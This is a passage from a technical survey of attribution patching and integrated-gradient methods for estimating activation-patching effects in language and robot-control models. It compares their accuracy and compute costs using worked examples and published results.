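Integrated gradients extends the same idea to many points. It averages the gradients along the straight line between two activations and multiplies the average by the difference between them. As the number of points grows, the result approaches the integral of f′, which is f(1) − f(0), the exact effect, however much the metric curves. This holds even if the path crosses a kink in a ReLU, but not if a mixture-of-experts model suddenly switches experts, because no gradient along the path includes the jump.

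For the patch from 4 to −4, we can divide the path into equal pieces and take the gradient at the midpoint of each. Two pieces give an estimated drop of 0.840, three give 0.991, five give 0.968 and ten give 0.965. The true drop is 0.964.

The placement of the points matters when there are few of them. Published formulas often divide the path into m equal steps and include only one of its ends. Hanna and colleagues include the clean end and leave out the corrupted one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, do the reverse. On the patch from 4 to 0, five points give

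- 0.388 with the clean end included,
- 0.574 with the corrupted end included,
- 0.482, which is correct to three decimals, with each point in the middle of its step.

A one-sided sum over m points has an error of about (f′(1) − f′(0))/(2m), so doubling the number of points only halves the error. If the points are shifted by half a step so that they are centred, doubling their number cuts the error to about a quarter. The shift needs at most one extra forward pass.

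Zhang and Wang tested integrated gradients on attention heads, moving one head at a time and using ten points. These are the top-5 relative errors, which cover only the heads with the largest exact effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 17.3% |
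| Gemma-2-2B, factual prompts | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual prompts | 68.7% | 63.9% |

The last three rows are surprising, because with enough points the integral for one head equals its exact effect. Adding points doesn't seem to remove the error, which was 18.5% with 35 points on IOI in Pythia-410M. The steep part of the path may be so narrow that even 35 points miss it, or the integrated and measured effects may differ in some other way. Until someone explains the error, these figures are weak evidence about how accurate integrated gradients can be.

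The method also requires a lot of computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points for each head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while exact patching would need only 1,024 forward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that the backward passes would take about 25 GPU-days for one task.

### Moving everything together

Moving all the activations at once takes less compute. At each point on the path, the model runs with every component, or just its input embeddings, set to a blend of the clean and corrupted values. One backward pass then gives a gradient for every component, so the number of passes doesn't depend on how many components there are. But each component's gradient also reflects changes in all the others.

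In the product example, M = xy, and x and y both go from 1 to 0. The gradient with respect to x is y, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the joint path and averages ½. Multiplying this average by the gap of −1 gives x a score of −0.5. Averaging the gradients of the clean and corrupted runs gives the same score. This score is x's share of the total change of −1, and y's share is also −0.5. It differs from the effect of patching x alone, which is −1 for noising and 0 for denoising.

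The score for x is again −0.5 in the OR example, M = x + y − xy. A shared score therefore detects components in both ANDs and ORs but can't distinguish between the two.

Multiplying the gap by the average of the clean and corrupted gradients gives the mean of the noising score and the sign-reversed denoising score, so the result doesn't show how much those two scores differ.

Even the sign can mislead. Take the earlier example where an attention weight σ(z) multiplies a value v, with z going from 4 to 0 and v from +1 to −1. For z, the results are:

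| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact noising effect | −0.48 |
| Exact denoising effect, sign reversed | +0.48 |
| Average of clean and corrupted gradients, times the gap | +0.46 |
| Joint path with many points | +0.18 |

Lowering the attention weight hurts when v is positive and helps when v is negative. The sigmoid here is steepest near the corrupted end, where v is negative, so both shared scores are positive. Neither is close to 0, the mean of the two exact effects.

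Blending only the input embeddings causes another problem, because activations inside the model don't move in straight lines. Suppose the input s goes from 1 to 0, a component's activation is a = s², and the metric is a². The exact effect of taking a from 1 to 0 is −1. Along the input path, the gradient 2a averages ⅔, so the score is −0.67, and using more points doesn't remove the error. The formula multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, without accounting for how fast the activation changes at each point.

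### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is the version of attribution patching that scores connections between components. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Hanna and colleagues replaced this gradient with the average of gradients taken along the path between the corrupted and clean input embeddings, and called the result EAP-IG. With one step, their formula takes the gradient only on the clean run and reduces to ordinary EAP.

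They tried between 2 and 50 steps on IOI, Greater-Than and a gender-bias task. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit for Greater-Than, but all larger numbers gave similarly high faithfulness. Three would probably have been enough, but they chose five to leave a margin.

They then compared the GPT-2 small circuits built from each method's scores. On their scale, 1 means the circuit performs like the full model and 0 means it performs like the model on corrupted prompts.

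| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|
| IOI | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6; exact patching passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | EAP and EAP-IG pass 0.8, but trail exact patching in circuits of up to 500 connections |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital to country | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP stays at 0 until 1,000 connections; EAP-IG avoids this failure |
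| Naming an item's category | EAP-IG leads by a wide, growing margin |

On the last task, EAP-IG with KL divergence as its metric reached full faithfulness at 2,000 connections, while EAP reached only half. Circuits from exact patching didn't reach full faithfulness either. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have done so well partly because it left out heads that hurt performance. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG also did better than EAP wherever the two differed noticeably.

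The evidence that EAP-IG estimates patching effects more accurately than EAP is mixed. Its scores correlated better with the exact effects on every task, with correlations always above 0.8. But its errors weren't consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the connections agreed less well with the exact ranking than EAP's did. Its ranking agreed better only among roughly the top 50 connections. This may be because each score along the joint path measures a share of the total change, which needn't match the effect of patching that connection alone.

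### The two-run average as a rival

Hanna and colleagues, at Nanda's suggestion, also tested the plain average of the clean and corrupted gradients. EAP-IG with five steps beat this average only on subject–verb agreement. The average did better than EAP-IG with two steps, although both use two gradients.

The placement of the points may explain that last result. Two-step EAP-IG takes its gradients at the clean end and halfway. When the input to a sigmoid goes from 4 to 0, the gradients at those two points give an estimated drop of 0.245, while the gradients at the two ends give 0.535, much closer to the true drop of 0.482.

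Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, adopted the average because it needs less computation and had performed about as well. They paired prompts that differ only in one attribute of a task, such as the name of the indirect object, and used the average to find where a model represents that attribute. They present the average as approximating the effect of noising, but the product example shows that it can be off by half even when each run's gradient is exact for its own patch. This error matters less for their purpose of locating the attribute.

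Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much circuits change when a researcher resamples the prompts, rewords them or alters the settings. They tested four estimators, the average, EAP and two forms of EAP-IG, using Hanna and colleagues' public library. They first computed exact effects for every connection in GPT-2 small on IOI, and these already varied widely from prompt to prompt. The gradient approximations added further noise, and no combination of settings consistently gave more stable circuits. Using more gradient points can reduce the approximation error, but it can't remove the variation in the exact effects.

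### Moving one layer at a time

Marks and colleagues scored features from sparse autoencoders in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. For each attention block, MLP and point in the residual stream, they moved all the features there together and averaged the gradients at ten points along the way. This avoids both the curved paths and the mixing between layers, because the activations themselves move in a straight line and earlier blocks stay at their clean values.

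Marks and colleagues argue that components can share a path if none of them feeds into another. Some mixing remains, because two features in the same block can still interact in a later layer. If that layer multiplies them together, each gets half of the joint change, as in the product example.

They found that ordinary attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients improved these estimates significantly. The underestimates match the difficulties Nanda had with the first MLP and the residual stream in GPT-2 small.

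Ten points have since become a common choice for such features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses ten with replacement activations from another prompt, and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten with replacement activations of zero. However, accuracy can vary between models. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) compared approximate with actual effects and found relatively poor agreement before layer 6, which extends much deeper into the model than Marks and colleagues had reported. It suggests several possible causes, including the quality of the autoencoders and the difficulty of the task.

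### Benchmark results

Mueller and colleagues tested both forms of integrated gradients in their benchmark, one blending inputs and the other blending activations. One of their measures, the circuit performance ratio, averages performance over many circuit sizes. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), it rewards circuits for including components that help the model with the task. On the private test set, the input version scored higher than EAP in 9 of 11 combinations of model and task, and the activation version did so in 8. The input version beat the activation version in 8 combinations and tied with it in one.

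These scores don't show which method estimates effects best. A score of 1 corresponds to the full model, and a circuit from the input version reached 3.03 in one case. That circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain, probably by leaving out components that lower performance. When the benchmark instead measured how closely the circuits matched the full model, EAP was more competitive.

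Published step counts also need careful reading, because EAP-IG with one step is not always the same as EAP. The two are identical in Hanna and colleagues' formula, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that in this benchmark they take the gradient at different inputs.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found little agreement between EAP-IG and relevance patching across five models and six tasks. The two methods' scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits, made from the top 10% of components on each prompt, had an overlap of 0.23 for the same task, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. In the two Gemma-2 models, more than 90% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were whole MLPs. These MLPs may be important for every task, but a model has few enough of them to patch exactly.

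### Bending the path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, tried to improve on the straight path. For one IOI connection, they found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, so some of EAP-IG's five points contributed almost nothing. Their method builds its path step by step, each time moving the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation.

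In GPT-2 small, they compared circuits that kept 2.5% of the connections:

| Method | Faithfulness, IOI | Faithfulness, Greater-Than | Time, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The gain on IOI is large. However, a near-zero gradient in a flat region is correct, because the metric barely changes there. It causes an error only when too few points sample the steep part, which using more points or placing them better could fix.

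EAP-GP's curved path also means that its scores need not approach the exact effect, even for one component. An integral along a curved path has to multiply each gradient by the movement at that point, whereas EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the endpoints. Using more than five steps sometimes made its circuits worse, which the researchers attribute partly to unstable gradients near the corrupted end. The method is better understood as a way to rank connections than as a way to estimate their effects.

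In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked components without a replacement activation. They took 100 examples of a task, wrote five paraphrases of each, and computed the gradient with respect to the model's weights. In each layer, they used singular value decomposition to find the few directions these gradients shared, and scored each head by how much its weights contributed to those directions.

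On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the resulting rankings were comparable to or better than those from EAP and EAP-IG. On IOI, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's top ten. The method takes 500 gradients per task, as many as five-step EAP-IG on 100 prompt pairs. It has no gap and doesn't estimate patching effects, so its success suggests that a method can rank heads well without estimating their effects accurately.

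### What each choice costs

The table shows the compute needed to score all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on one prompt pair, with each head patched at all positions at once. Each backward pass counts as two forward passes, following Nanda.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from the clean run | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient halfway, everything moved together | 3 | 1 | 5 |
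| Average of clean and corrupted runs | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| EAP-IG path, 5 points | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Exact patching of each head | 146 | 0 | 146 |
| One layer at a time, 10 points | 122 | 120 | 362 |
| One head at a time, 10 points | 1,442 | 1,440 | 4,322 |

Exact patching scores heads with less computation than either of the last two methods, so there is little reason to integrate layer by layer just for heads. For the model's 36,864 neurons, exact patching takes more computation than either method. It needs nearly 37,000 forward passes, while moving one MLP at a time still takes the equivalent of 362.

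The measured times fit these counts. EAP-IG took 3.9 times as long as EAP in the IOI comparison above, and 3.1 times as long when Zhang and Wang timed both on GPT-2 small.

### Checking that there are enough points

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients, recommend using 20 to 300 points to get within 5% of the integral. Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons why EAP-IG works with fewer. Finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral, and a clean and a corrupted prompt are probably much closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline.

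For a path through the input embeddings, the embeddings' scores should add up to the difference in the metric between the corrupted and clean runs. Checking this takes almost no extra computation. If swapping one name token takes the logit difference from 3.5 to −3.5, that token's score should be −7, because no other embedding changes. A score of −5 means that the path needs more points or better-placed ones. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the exact integral always passes this test but a sampled one may not. It computed exact integrals for networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, and found that the error from the usual sampling was surprisingly high.

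This check covers only the total, and errors in individual scores can cancel. A second check, for the scores of internal components, is to increase the number of points until the scores stop changing. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared scores from 1 to 256 points with scores from 300 on an image classifier and settled on 128. For a language model, a researcher could check whether the highest-scoring components stay the same with 5, 10 and 20 points on a few prompts. Stable scores have converged to the value for the chosen path, which may still differ from the patching effect. In the product example, the joint path gives −0.5 with any number of centred points.

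## Detecting and correcting estimates whose gap is too large

Attribution patching gives a score for each component but no exact effects to compare the scores with. The check that takes the least compute is to take the gradient at another point along the patch and see whether the estimate changes. For example, when an attention score falls from 4 to 0, taking the gradient at the halfway point instead of the clean end raises the estimated drop in the attention weight from 0.071 to 0.420. This sixfold change shows that the slope is far from constant, so neither estimate is safe to report.

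For a single component, an exact patch is quicker than this check. The practical version moves every component halfway at once, which takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole model. This flags some correct estimates as wrong, because the other components have moved too. In the product example, M = xy, the estimate for x changes from the correct −1 to −0.5.

The check can also miss a steep stretch away from the midpoint. If the attention score z goes from 20 to −4, the attention weight falls by 0.98, but the gradients at the start and the midpoint both give an estimated drop of less than 0.01.

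For a few important components, a researcher can plot the metric at several points between the two activations, as Syed and colleagues did for their outliers. The last point gives the exact effect, and the rest of the curve helps explain why the estimate failed. If the curve bends gently, taking the gradient at a few more points along the path would give a good estimate, but those points could easily miss a sudden step.

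### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang propose a score that compares the leading error of an estimate with the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

Half the numerator is the size of the curvature term from the Taylor expansion. A score of 0.1 means this term is a tenth of the estimate, and a score of 1 means it is as large as the estimate. The score is relative to the estimate because the exact effect isn't available at this stage.

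The score can differ from the actual error, as a share of the estimate, by at most L‖δ‖³/(6|Δ̂|), which is the earlier remainder bound divided by the estimate. In practice L is unknown, so this limit is hard to use. The attention weight σ(z) shows how far apart the two can be:

| Patch to z | Reliability score | Actual error as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3.5 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
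| 4 to 3 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 4 to 0 | 1.93 | 5.82 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.93 | 0.75 |
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 0.52 |

The score is accurate for the shortest gap and gets worse as the gap grows. It is the same for the patches from 4 to 0 and from 4 to 8, because reversing a gap changes neither the size of the curvature term nor the size of the estimate. The most worrying case is the last row, where the sigmoid has no curvature at zero, so the score is a perfect 0 even though the estimate is about twice the true change. Using the halfway gradient would reveal this error, since it lowers the estimate from 1.0 to 0.42.

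Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. They counted an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of all components. It flagged 89% of the bad estimates (recall), and 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision).

These rates imply that about 160 of every 1,000 estimates were bad. The threshold flags 400 of the 1,000, including about 144 of the bad ones, and misses about 18 bad ones. Patching everything flagged therefore takes 40% of the work of patching everything.

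The reported AUC is 0.70, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random scores would give 0.5. Based on the recall and precision above, using only the yes-or-no flag and breaking ties at random would give a higher AUC, about 0.79. So if all these figures describe the same sample, the flag is more informative than the exact score, and a score of 3 isn't a reason to worry more than a score of 0.5.

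The share of flagged components also varies between tests. In another experiment with the same threshold, Zhang and Wang flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting only these components lowered the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, respectively. The median is hard to lower this way because most components aren't flagged, so their estimates don't change.

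Because the score is relative, it can also be high for components that hardly matter. An estimate of 0.001 with an error of 0.001 has a score near 1, although no conclusion is likely to depend on it. For a shortlist, the absolute size of the curvature term, |½δᵀHδ|, is more useful, and unlike the score, it is still defined when the estimate is zero.

### Adding the curvature term to the estimate

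If the curvature term is known, it can also correct the estimate:

Δ̂₂ = ∇M(a) · δ + ½δᵀHδ

The remaining error is the cubic remainder Φ, so halving a small gap now cuts the error to about an eighth instead of a quarter.

The obstacle is the size of H. For GPT-2 small's residual stream at one position, H has 589,824 entries, and computing them all would take 768 extra backward passes. But the correction needs only the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, and software can compute this without ever forming H:

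1. Run the model forward, then backward to get the gradient g = ∇M(a), and keep the record of how the software computed g.
2. Multiply g by the gap to get a single number, g · δ, treating δ as a constant.
3. Run backward again from that number. Its gradient with respect to a is Hδ.
4. Multiply the result by δ and halve it.

This works because g · δ is the slope of the metric along the gap, so its gradient shows how that slope changes with each coordinate of the activation. Suppose again that M = xy, and that a patch moves (x, y) from (1, 1) to (2, 0). The gap δ is (1, −1), and M falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. The gradient of M is (y, x), so g · δ = y − x, which is 0 at the starting point, and attribution patching estimates no effect. The gradient of y − x is (−1, 1), and its dot product with the gap is −2. Half of that is −1, which matches the true effect.

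The correction is exact here because the curvature of xy is constant. With a changing curvature, a large gap can make the correction overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also propose a multi-step version, which divides the gap into K equal pieces. At the start of each piece, it takes a new gradient and a new Hessian-vector product, applies the corrected formula to that piece, and adds up the results. The limit on the error falls from L‖δ‖³/6 to L‖δ‖³/(6K²), so five steps lower it by a factor of 25. For the attention weight, the results are:

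| Patch to z | True change | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | −0.482 | −0.071 | −0.207 | −0.481 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.018 | 0.071 | −0.066 | 0.016 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.482 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.487 |

One correction step improves the estimate for the patch from 4 to 0, but for the patch from 4 to 8 it increases the error and gives the estimate the wrong sign. The sigmoid flattens out above 4, but the correction applies the curvature at 4 over the whole range to 8, so the corrected estimate has the attention weight falling. For the patch from 0 to 4, one step changes nothing because the curvature at 0 is zero.

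### How much the correction helps in language models

Zhang and Wang report these top-5 relative errors:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual prompts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual prompts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
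| Pythia-410M, factual prompts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

On IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama, five steps remove more than four fifths of the error. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, probably for the same reason that it fails for the patch from 4 to 8. But in a related test on the same model and task, with activations from another prompt, one step lowered the median error from 13.3% to 8.5%. The correction can therefore improve the estimate for the typical component while worsening the estimates for the most important ones. A sensible precaution is to compare the estimates from one step and from three or more, and to patch the component exactly if they disagree.

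On factual prompts in Pythia-410M and Gemma-2-2B, five steps left almost the same large errors as ten-point integrated gradients. When two methods agree this closely on a value far from the exact effect, more steps probably won't help. The agreement makes it more likely that the gradients and the exact patch measure slightly different interventions.

For typical components, one step lowered the median error from 4.1% to 1.1% for attention heads in Pythia-410M and from 45.4% to 13.6% for the residual stream. For neurons patched before their activation function, the median error fell from 35.2% to 11.7%, still well above the uncorrected error for neurons patched after the activation function.

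The correction can change which components are shortlisted. On IOI, attribution patching ranked head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small 27th, although its true rank was 7th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. One step of the correction raised its estimate to 0.404, about half the exact effect, and moved it up to 12th. The overlap between the estimated and exact top ten rose from 80% to 90%.

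Better estimates also tended to produce better circuits. Zhang and Wang compared six combinations of model and task on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Five-step scores gave circuits closer to the full model than ordinary edge attribution patching did in five of the six, and one-step scores did so in four. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, ordinary edge attribution patching did better than both.

### Comparison with integrated gradients at equal cost

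Each step of the correction takes two backward passes, so Zhang and Wang compared five steps with ten-point integrated gradients. They found no significant difference on seven of nine tasks. Five steps of the correction did better on IOI in GPT-2 small (3.0% against 3.3%) and in Qwen2.5-1.5B (2.9% against 3.2%).

Some of the figures are inconsistent. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the listed errors are 23.3% for five steps and 33.0% for integrated gradients, but the difference between them is given as 0.16 percentage points and described as a tie.

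They also report that on IOI in Pythia-410M, five steps were slightly more accurate than integrated gradients with 35 points and used less than a third of the compute. However, integrated gradients with ten points was more accurate than both (17.3% against 18.0% for five steps) and used the same compute as five steps, so this comparison isn't evidence that the correction needs less compute.

For a smooth metric, integrated gradients with well-placed points should in theory be more accurate than the multi-step correction for the same number of backward passes. If the third derivative along the path, f‴, is roughly constant, the error is about f‴/(6K²) for the correction with K steps and f‴/(24S²) for centred integrated gradients with S points. Equal numbers of backward passes means S = 2K, which makes the error of integrated gradients 16 times smaller. The correction uses half its backward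 passes to compute curvature at points it has already visited, while integrated gradients uses all of them on new points.

### The cost of separating one component from the others

The argument for using the correction depends on it taking little compute. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt for all components, and the corrected version took 2.2 seconds. The extra 1.4 seconds is far too short for a separate Hessian-vector product for each of the model's 384 heads, so the times appear to describe one product that all the components share.

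A shared product doesn't give the correction in the formula. Let Gᵢⱼ be the second derivative of the metric when components i and j both move along their gaps. The effect of patching component i alone depends only on Gᵢᵢ. But if all the gaps go into one product, the entry for component i is

Gᵢᵢ + Σ Gᵢⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

The terms in the sum describe interactions with the other components, which don't change when a researcher patches component i alone. In the product example, x has zero curvature of its own, but the interaction term is 1. A shared product therefore adds ½ and changes the correct −1 to −0.5. The joint halfway gradient gives the same result with less computation.

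These interactions can be much larger than a head's own curvature. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in Qwen3-8B on IOI, combining the interactions by taking the square root of their sum of squares. The median ratio of combined interactions to own curvature was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. A shared product for the whole model would therefore mostly measure interactions, unless they happened to cancel.

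A standard way to remove the interaction terms on average is to multiply each component's gap by a random sign before the product, then multiply that component's entry in the result by the same sign. This leaves each component's own curvature unchanged and makes each interaction term equally likely to be positive or negative. But with a ratio of 77, reducing the noise to the size of the own curvature would take about 6,000 products, far more than computing one product for each head.

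Zhang and Wang correctly define the correction using only the component's own curvature. They note that interactions matter for joint patches but not for ranking components patched alone, and describe their benchmark scores as exact scores for isolated connections. Their accuracy results also fit separate products better, since interactions as large as those in Qwen3-8B would have ruined most of the estimates. The accuracy and the speed may therefore come from different calculations. The same doubt applies to Llama-3.1-8B. They report five-step results for that model but call integrated gradients infeasible, even though they count ten backward passes per component for both methods.

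Computing a separate product for each component is too slow to be worthwhile for measuring effects. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that one product took 0.13 seconds, about as long as 15 exact patches at 0.009 seconds each. Part of this difference comes from running the exact patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time. But even without batching, an exact patch needs only a forward pass, while the correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes. The reliability score uses the same product, so computing it for one component also takes longer than measuring that component's exact effect.

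### Guided-AP: learning the error from a few exact patches

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses exact patches to correct the estimates for unpatched components. An exact patch shows the error in one component's estimate. If other components have similar errors, the same measurement can improve their estimates.

On a single prompt, the method has a budget of 256 exact patches for the neurons in one layer:

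1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each group.
2. Take the median of the 64 errors.
3. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error to the estimates of all neurons without an exact measurement.

The median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. For errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.12. A correction of 0.12 would be far too large for most neurons. The median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

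The sample also has to represent ordinary neurons. A correction based on the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of the nine combinations and almost doubled the error on IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

A simple alternative to Guided-AP takes the same time but patches only the largest estimates and leaves the rest alone. Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than this alternative in Gemma-2-9B across IOI, factual completion and subject–verb agreement. The reduction was 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. Guided-AP depends on errors sharing a sign. In Gemma, at least three quarters of the errors did so in about half of the layer–prompt pairs.

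They also timed several methods on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. The error here is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute exact effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
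| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, 4 points | 1.31% | 73.8 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125 |

Applying the five-step correction to 256 neurons took longer than running exact patching on all 14,336. Four-point integrated gradients was as accurate as the five-step correction and took less than half the time, as the theory above suggests.

Guided-AP does reduce the error, but the error was already small. Both Guided-AP and the simple alternative found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who only wants a shortlist gains little from Guided-AP. It matters more to someone who needs good estimates for thousands of neurons with small effects. Measuring such small effects also requires careful arithmetic. When the researchers scored the same estimates against a more precise readout of the metric, the error reduction on IOI in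 Gemma fell from 17% to 10%. It returned to 16% when they used the precise readout for the exact patches too.

### Correcting averages over many prompts

Guided-AP can also use each component's error on earlier prompts to correct later estimates. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads' effects across 50 prompts, measuring the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. They then used attribution patching to estimate each head's average effect over 100 new prompts, and added the head's average error from the earlier prompts to that estimate.

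On factual completion, this correction lowered the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patches on the new prompts. The measurements covered fewer than a fifth of the heads, so a small group of heads must have caused most of the error. Using the exact effects from the earlier prompts directly as the averages was 6 to 15 times worse than using them to correct the estimates.

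The method failed on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Here the researchers measured each head on the prompts where its estimate was largest, and its error on those prompts may be quite different from its error on the rest. Choosing the prompts for each head at random would avoid this bias. On subject–verb agreement, the correction had no clear benefit.

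The earlier measurements also take time. Where the correction helped, the researchers project that it would save more time than the measurements take after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis with fewer prompts, the time is better spent patching the activations with the largest estimates on the prompts of interest.

### A failure in a robot control model

All these corrections assume that the original estimates contain some useful information. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes a model where they contained almost none. The paper covers π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, two models that receive camera images and a written instruction and produce the movements of a robot arm.

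The researchers changed the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming an object that wasn't there, and deleting the instruction. The metric was the squared error between the model's predicted movement and a recorded demonstration. They patched clean activations from each layer's attention block into the corrupted run and took the gradient in that same run, so the estimates and exact effects were for the same direction of patching.

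The correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T but 0.089 in π0.5, which isn't significantly different from zero. Attribution patching underestimated the effect in most of the π0.5 layers tested.

Attribution patching did worst on reversed directions. In four layers of π0.5, restoring the clean activation lowered the prediction error by 0.05 to 0.35, but attribution patching predicted a rise of 0.0002 to 0.0013. These estimates had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small. Across the layers where exact patching was also run, attribution patching ranked reversed directions as the change with the largest positive effect, although their exact effect was negative.

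Leaving out the reversed directions raised the Pearson correlation only to 0.097 and the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, so most of the problem remained.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the model may have a threshold or a saturated region that only reversed directions reach, but they didn't test this. The cause of the wrong signs probably lies inside the model, because the metric can't explain them. Squared error curves upwards, so if the predicted movement changed linearly, the exact effect would be higher than the estimate, but here it was lower.

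Each patch also replaced a large component, the output of a whole attention block, and the median errors for whole layers and the residual stream in language models suggest caution with patches of this size. But patches of the same kind gave good estimates in GR00T, so a researcher can't assume that attribution patching works in one model because it worked in a similar one. Checking whether the method works requires exact patches in the model under study, which is how Wulff and Cangelosi found the problem.

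### A sequence for checking the estimates

Suppose a researcher wants to find which of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small matter for IOI, patching each neuron at all positions together. If the researcher were studying the 144 heads instead, it would be simpler to patch each one exactly and skip the estimates.

The screen uses attribution patching with the gradient taken in the run that receives the patch, the neurons patched after their activation function, and the logit difference as the metric. This takes about as much compute as four forward passes. The 200 neurons with the largest absolute scores form a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues likewise propose attribution patching as a filter before exact patching.

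The flagging step takes one more gradient with all activations moved halfway to their patched values, which requires about as much compute as three forward passes. It adds to the shortlist the neurons that have a large score at the halfway point but not at the start. If there are 100 of them, a shortlist of 200 neurons grows to 300. This step can catch important neurons that the first gradient underestimated.

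To correct the estimates, the researcher can exactly patch 64 neurons outside the shortlist, chosen across the full range of scores as in Guided-AP. If the errors for these neurons mostly share a sign and are close together, they can add the median error to the other estimates outside the shortlist. If the errors are scattered, the estimates should stay as they are. If the exact effects in this sample are as large as those on the shortlist, the screening has failed, as it did in π0.5, and the researcher should patch larger blocks exactly and then search within the blocks that have large effects.

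Even if none of the 64 tested neurons has a large effect, up to about 5% of the remaining neurons, or more than 1,600, still could, so the shortlist may be incomplete. A better check is to patch all the neurons outside the shortlist at once in each layer, which takes 12 more forward passes. A large effect means that the list is missing either a single important neuron or many that work together. A small effect suggests that the list is complete, although large positive and negative effects could still cancel.

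Any claim about a particular neuron should rest on an exact patch of that neuron, so each of the 300 neurons on the shortlist needs its own exact patch. A claim that a group of neurons carries the information about who gave the drink also requires patching the whole group together, because the exact effects of single neurons may not add up to the effect of the group.

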